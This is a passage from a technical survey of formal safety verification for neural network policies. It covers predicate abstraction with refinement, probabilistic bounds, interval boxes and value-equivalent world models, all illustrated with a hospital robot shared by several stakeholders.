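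The solver receives the network as a set of formulas, one for each neuron. Each hidden neuron outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive and zero otherwise, so the solver has to consider two cases for it. The networks in the experiments had two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons each. The largest therefore had 128 hidden neurons and, in principle, 2¹²⁸ combinations of cases.

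A general-purpose solver could seldom handle this. Vinzent and colleagues made the method practical by first letting whole-number variables take any real value, which allowed them to use Marabou, a solver built for neural networks. If Marabou finds no suitable state among the real numbers, there is none among the whole numbers either. If it returns a state with, say, d = 4.5, the verifier searches again, once with d ≤ 4 and once with d ≥ 5.

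In 2022, people still supplied the predicates by hand. Vinzent and colleagues began with a few threshold predicates and added more until the abstraction distinguished every state. The running time was typically lowest with an intermediate number of predicates. When there are few, each query takes a long time because each cell covers a large region in which the network can behave in many ways. Adding predicates makes the queries easier, but the number of cells grows exponentially.

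This complicates the case for small separate abstractions. For a neural policy, one party's four cells might take longer to check than a somewhat finer model, and another party's predicates could speed up a proof that doesn't logically need them. But the speedup depends on what the predicates describe. In the Blocksworld tasks, a policy moves blocks between stacks and must not leave too many on the table. The model also records the cost of moving each block, which matters least for safety. Verification was fastest when the predicates covered everything except these costs, and adding cost predicates slowed it down again. A party whose terms are irrelevant to everyone else's constraints would probably slow the verification of a shared model in the same way.

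Fixing the policy also limits which cells the search can reach. With many predicates, verifying a neural policy sometimes took less time than verifying the same model with every action allowed. Vinzent and colleagues point out that a verifier could build the graph for all possible starting states and then use it to answer any safety question. They add that this would lose much of the reduction, which they found crucial. Parties that agree on the starting states could still share a graph if its predicates cover all their constraints.

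The method proved the Blocksworld policies safe from every starting cell, and policies for a sliding-tile puzzle safe from 4,839 of 4,900. On Racetrack, a driving task, it proved nothing until the abstraction separated every state. Listing the reachable states instead settled Racetrack in under a second but ran out of memory on all the other tasks.

### False paths caused by the network

A year later, *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann) used counterexample-guided refinement to find the predicates automatically. The method had to handle a new kind of false alarm, in which the world allows every step of a path but the network would not follow that path.

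Suppose the robot's network has learned to brake when a person is within 5 metres and to accelerate otherwise. The verifier starts with the patients' two predicates, near (d ≤ 2) and fast (v ≥ 3). It reports a path on which a person walks towards the robot from 9 metres away while the robot accelerates six times and then brakes once. This would put the robot at speed 4 with the person 3 metres away, then at speed 3 with the person 2 metres away, which the patients forbid. The real robot would have braked at 5 metres. The abstract model allows this path only because the far-and-fast cell also contains states such as d = 9, v = 4, where the network does accelerate.

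The verifier first checks whether the world allows the sequence of actions. If so, it takes one concrete run with those actions and checks which action the network chooses in each state. Here the network's choice first differs from the sequence at d = 5, v = 4. The best of the paper's methods, witness splitting, compares this state with a witness, which is another state in the same cell for which the network chooses the action the path requires. It then adds a predicate that separates the two states.

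The new predicate depends on which witness the solver returns. If the witness is d = 9, the predicate is d < 9. Then d = 5 and d = 8 stay in the same cell, so the same false path can recur with another witness. If the witness is d = 6, the predicate is d < 6, which is where the network changes its decision. In both cases, the predicate describes the network and need not match a threshold in any stakeholder's constraint.

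Testing one concrete run is much easier than checking the whole path with the solver, because the solver would need a separate copy of the network for every step. The test can miss a real violation, because the network might follow a different run with the same actions. Vinzent and colleagues prove that the loop still ends with the right answer, because every round splits at least one cell of a finite model.

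The verifier had up to 12 hours for each of 27 policies. It proved 14 safe, found violations in six and reached no result for the other seven. The table shows some of the successful proofs, all for policies that ignore the cost of moves.

| Task | Neurons per layer | Final predicates | Rounds of refinement | Rounds caused by the network | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 blocks | 16 | 19 | 10 | 3 | 9 s |
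| 6 blocks | 16 | 40 | 23 | 4 | 255 s |
| 6 blocks | 64 | 34 | 19 | 7 | 5,934 s |
| 8 blocks | 16 | 64 | 32 | 7 | 29,156 s |
| 8-tile puzzle | 64 | 128 | 66 | 12 | 42,286 s |

The running time depends only partly on the number of predicates. With six blocks, the larger network needed fewer predicates than the smaller one but took 23 times as long.

Vinzent and colleagues put the method's limit at around 80 predicates, with some exceptions. Two proofs for the puzzle used 123 and 128 predicates, and each took over 11 hours. These totals include every predicate the proof needs, not only the terms in the safety condition. Even with four blocks and one condition, the verifier used at least 19. If four parties each needed 20 predicates and had none in common, a shared model would reach the limit, while each separate model would need only 20.

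For comparison, Vinzent and colleagues encoded the networks for nuXmv, a general-purpose model checker, and tried several of its methods. None proved any policy safe, although at least one was faster on three of the six unsafe policies. Two of the methods also used predicate abstraction with refinement, so the success seems to depend on treating the network specially and not on abstraction alone.

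### When a counterexample is a set of paths

Vinzent's group has since extended the method to worlds where an action can have several outcomes with known probabilities (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026, *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction*). The world model may also leave some choices open, and the verifier assumes the worst about them. It checks whether the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state, from the worst permitted start, stays within a given limit.

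A single path is then usually not enough to show a violation. Suppose the hospital's limit on the probability of a collision is 0.10, and the abstract model has two paths to a collision from the same starting cell, each with probability 0.06. Neither path breaks the limit alone, but their combined probability is 0.12. The counterexample is therefore a set of paths, along with a starting cell and a way of settling the open choices.

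Such a set can be a false alarm even if every path in it is real. For example, the first path might be possible only if the robot starts with its battery at 4, and the second only if it starts at 6. The abstract model merges these two starting states and adds the risks of both paths, although the robot's risk from either start is only 0.06.

The verifier therefore has to check whether the world allows each path, whether the network would follow each path, whether the world allows enough of the paths from one common start, and whether the network would follow those paths from one common start. If the paths need different starts, the verifier adds thresholds to separate those starts. In the battery example, it would add b ≤ 4, which puts the two starts in different cells.

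The last check is only partial because an exact one would need a kind of solver that hardly exists yet for neural networks. A failed check leads to more refinement but never to a false verdict, and the procedure still terminates.

The verifier can test a single limit on the worst-case chance, or it can tighten a lower and an upper bound on that chance until they are at most 0.05 apart. Vinzent and colleagues ran the second version on 32 combinations of task and policy, allowing 12 hours and 4 gigabytes of memory, and it finished on 16. The table gives examples, again for policies that ignore the cost of moves.

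| Task | Neurons per layer | Bounds on the chance of failure | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 blocks | 16 | 0.37 to 0.41 | 18 s |
| 4 blocks | 64 | 0.17 to 0.19 | 7,553 s |
| 6 blocks | 32 | 0.27 to 0.30 | 14,227 s |
| 8 blocks | 32 | 0.95 to 1 | 31,376 s |
| 8-tile puzzle | 32 | 0.10 to 1 | unfinished |
| Transport | 16 | 0.10 to 1 | unfinished |

Ten of the 16 finished runs showed that the policy was almost certain to fail from its worst start. This is useful to know, but finding a likely failure is easier than ruling one out. The other six runs put an upper bound below 1 on the chance of failure, five of them with four blocks and one with six. Three unfinished runs, all with four blocks, also gave such a bound. No run gave a useful guarantee for eight blocks, the puzzle or the Transport task, in which a truck may drop its packages. The lowest upper bound was 0.19, far too high for a hospital,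 but the matching lower bound of 0.17 shows that this was due to the policy rather than the verification.

The published results don't include the number of predicates, so they don't show whether the earlier limit of about 80 has changed. They do show a new bottleneck. In eight cases, the set of paths grew beyond 10,000, and six of those runs didn't finish. In six cases, the verifier spent more than half its time analysing counterexamples. A combined constraint such as "no party's rule is broken" could make the sets of paths even larger, because they would include paths to every party's violations.

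Looser limits can be quicker to prove. For one four-block policy with a true worst-case chance between 0.27 and 0.28, proving a limit of 0.5 took 399 seconds and proving a limit of 0.3 took 805. Two parties with these limits would need 1,204 seconds for separate runs, while the single run that found both bounds on the chance took 1,145 seconds and was enough to check both limits. However, these parties care about the same event, so they share all their predicates.

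Five established probabilistic model checkers, including PRISM and Storm, ran out of time or memory on nearly every task. Storm solved one task in 180 seconds, and the new method solved it in under 80. These tools aren't designed for neural networks, so Vinzent and colleagues had to encode the networks as ordinary components of the model.

### Cells made of intervals

*Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2020) studies controllers whose states are real numbers. Its cells are boxes instead of sets defined by predicates, and each box gives an interval for each variable. For the robot, one box might be "d between 4.0 and 5.5, v between 2 and 3". The paper's algorithm, MOSAIC, splits a box in half repeatedly until the network provably chooses the same action throughout each piece, or the pieces become too small to be worth splitting. It then calculates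 which states the system could reach next from each piece. The environment is deterministic except for faults, which are the source of the probabilities. In the tests, each action had a 20% chance of happening twice.

The parties' constraints influence these boxes much less. The network's decisions and the system's motion determine most of the boxes, and a constraint only marks a box as failing if the box contains a failing state. A new party would therefore add marks to the boxes without multiplying their number. But if a box lies across the party's threshold, the whole box counts as failing, so the party may need finer boxes to get a useful bound.

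The number of abstract states still grows quickly. MOSAIC covered only seven time steps on both test problems. For a pendulum, which has two variables, it used up to about 160,000 abstract states, or 225,000 after 50 rounds of refinement, and took about 50 minutes. For balancing a pole on a cart, which has four variables, it needed up to 75,000 states and 30 minutes. A hospital that needs a guarantee for a whole shift would need far more than seven steps.

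In *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Bacci and Parker study policies that choose their actions at random. Such a policy may choose "brake" with a probability of 0.7 in one state and 0.8 in another state in the same box, so a sound abstraction must allow a range of probabilities for each step.

In *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies with Abstract Training*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) divide the states into cells before training rather than after. They then train the network on the cells, so it behaves identically everywhere within a cell, and the verifier can determine that behavior by running the network once. They also reuse abstract states during the search, and report tighter upper bounds over longer periods than the previous best method.

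The drawback is that the policy must treat all states in a cell alike. If one cell covers distances of 4 and 5 metres, the robot can't brake at one and accelerate at the other. If a party joins after training with a threshold that falls inside a cell, the verifier can split the cell, but the policy will still treat both halves alike. The parties would therefore do better to agree on their thresholds before training starts.

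These three methods bound the risk over a fixed number of steps. The 2026 method from Vinzent's group does not limit the number of steps, but it requires integer variables with a limited range. These differences make the results hard to compare directly.

### What a learned world model must preserve

All these methods need somebody to supply the concrete world model. If a system learns that model from data, its designers can choose what the model must represent accurately. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a model needs to be accurate only for the purposes it will serve.

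Their definition uses the Bellman operator, which takes a policy π and a function v that gives each state a score. For each state s, it computes

E[r(s, A) + γ v(S′)],

where A is the policy's action, r is the reward for it, S′ is the next state, and γ is a discount factor below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if the operator gives the same results in both models for every policy and function in those sets.

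For the hospital, each violation of a party's terms could count as a reward of 1, so that v is the party's expected discounted number of violations from each state. The true operator leaves this function unchanged. If a learned model is value equivalent for the robot's policy and this function, its operator also leaves the function unchanged. With γ below 1, each operator leaves only one function unchanged, so the learned model gives the correct expected discounted number of violations for that party. For a fixed policy, the model therefore needs to be value equivalent for only one function per party, however crude it is in other ways.

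Adding a function can rule out models but never admit new ones. For example, a model that omits the battery may produce the right figure for the patients but the wrong one for the facilities department. In predicate abstraction, a new party adds cells to the model, whereas here it reduces the choice of models and is likely to rule out the simplest ones first.

Grimm and colleagues also calculate how fast the set of equivalent models shrinks, assuming the rewards are known. With |S| states, |A| actions, m suitably independent policies and k independent functions, the set's dimension, which is the number of quantities that remain free, is at most |S| × (|S||A| − mk). For the robot's 1,000 states and two actions, a model has 1,998,000 free quantities before any requirements. With one policy and three parties' functions, the limit is 1,997,000, so almost all the quantities remain free. With two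 independent policies and 1,000 independent functions, the limit is zero, and only the true model is left.

A function that is a weighted sum of functions already on the list adds no new requirement, so it doesn't reduce the choice of model. For example, the model wouldn't have to change for a regulator who wants the total expected number of violations, because that is just the sum of the parties' functions. The chance that at least one constraint fails is not always such a sum, so it may add a requirement.

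A model used to check one fixed policy needs to be accurate only about the actions that policy takes. Finding a new policy also requires accuracy about the alternatives, so each party's function adds more requirements to the model.

*VPFlow* (2026) applies the same principle to systems that plan how to reach a goal. Its world model only has to predict a representation that has the same value for that goal as the next state. If the goal were to protect the patients, the model could confuse a locked drawer with an unlocked one, since both have the same value for the patients. The pharmacy would then need its own model, or a shared one that also preserved the pharmacy's values.

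However, value equivalence doesn't provide a certificate. To confirm that a model is equivalent for a party's function, the verifier would need the true function, which it is still trying to compute. A learned model can also be only almost equivalent, and a small error may make an unsafe policy look safe, whereas an over-approximation can err only by raising false alarms.

### How many goals determine the whole model

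If stakeholders have enough different goals, a system's value estimates for those goals may determine a unique world model. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) studies when this happens. It assumes that the policies and rewards for each goal are known, and looks for transition probabilities that would make the value estimates consistent with them.

The answer depends on whether the world is random. In a finite world where each action has one definite result, a single typical goal can be enough. It gives every state a different value, so the value after a step identifies the next state, whereas a predicate can only separate states into two groups.

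In a random world, the value of a step is only an average over the states it might lead to. Suppose three states have values of 0, 0.5 and 1 for some goal. A step with an average value of 0.5 might always lead to the middle state, or it might lead to each of the other two half the time. A second goal, for which the middle state has a value of 1 and the others 0, would distinguish these cases, since the average would be 1 in the first and 0 in the second. In general, Letcher and colleagues' guarantee for random finite worlds requires goals that span the state space, and so at least as many goals as states.

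Fewer goals sometimes work in practice. In a small maze called FourRooms, one goal was enough for almost perfect recovery when movement was deterministic, four when wind could push the agent, and 20 when the agent could be teleported at random. In a simulated robot arm with continuous states, four goals gave an accurate model, even of variables that no reward directly depended on.

Related work starts from behaviour instead of values. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent able to reach a wide enough variety of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that more complex goals require a more accurate model. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment or act at random, though random behaviour gives a less accurate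 estimate of the model.

These results suggest that an AI trained to serve many parties will tend to contain a detailed world model, even if nobody intended to build one. A verifier could extract that model and abstract it separately for each constraint. But the extracted model is only as accurate as the agent's own estimates. If the robot's estimates wrongly rule out visitors running, the policy and the extracted model will both contain that error, and the proof won't reveal it.

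### Models at several levels of detail

The framework of Dalrymple and colleagues allows a set of world models, so a hospital might use a coarse model of the whole building, a finer one of each floor and a very detailed one of the corridor around the robot.

One objection is that whoever chooses the coarse model also decides what is guaranteed. How serious this is depends on how the model merges states. If each coarser model over-approximates the next finer one, a proof for the coarsest model also holds for every finer one, so a poor choice of cells can at most prevent a proof.

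Learned models often replace a group of states with their average behaviour, which removes this protection. Suppose a model merges all distances from 3 to 9 metres. In the training data, a person in this group comes within 2 metres at the next step 5% of the time. The true figure is 30% from exactly 3 metres and zero from further away. If the hospital's limit is 10%, a robot that starts 3 metres from somebody passes verification under the averaged model, although the real risk is three times the limit. The robot would fail under an abstraction that kept the whole range from 0 to 30%. It would also fail under an averaged model with a different grouping, so the guarantee can depend on how the states are grouped.

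The parties could ask for ranges instead of averages, but someone would still have to justify the ranges. Data can support a statement such as "the true probability lies in this range with 99% confidence", which is weaker than a proof about every behaviour. If the ranges for 100 steps each have a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 100%. A larger shared vocabulary makes the ranges harder to justify, because it divides the same data among more cells.

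ARIA's programme is unlikely to settle these questions soon, because its first application is cybersecurity. Proofs in that field are often about software, whose behaviour a programming language defines exactly. Success there would be good evidence for the proof tools, but weaker evidence about world models that have to predict what people do.

### The missing experiment

None of these experiments on neural policies varies the number of parties. Each run by Vinzent's group has one unsafe condition, and Bacci and Parker's controllers have one set of failure states. Letcher and colleagues vary the number of goals, but they measure how well the goals reveal a world model, not how large an abstraction becomes or how long a proof takes. The closest evidence on the computation required is still Mordan's comparison of five to 30 rules on Linux drivers, which involves neither neural networks nor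 probabilities.

The existing benchmarks would make such an experiment fairly easy. In Blocksworld, one party could limit the number of blocks on the table, a second could limit the cost of moving a particular block, and others could forbid particular stacks. The verifier could then check the same network for one party, two parties and so on, with shared and with separate predicates, and record the number of predicates, the number of cells and the time for each. Because very coarse cells make queries to a neural network slow, the shared model might be faster for the first few parties, but nobody has measured how many parties it would take for that advantage to end.
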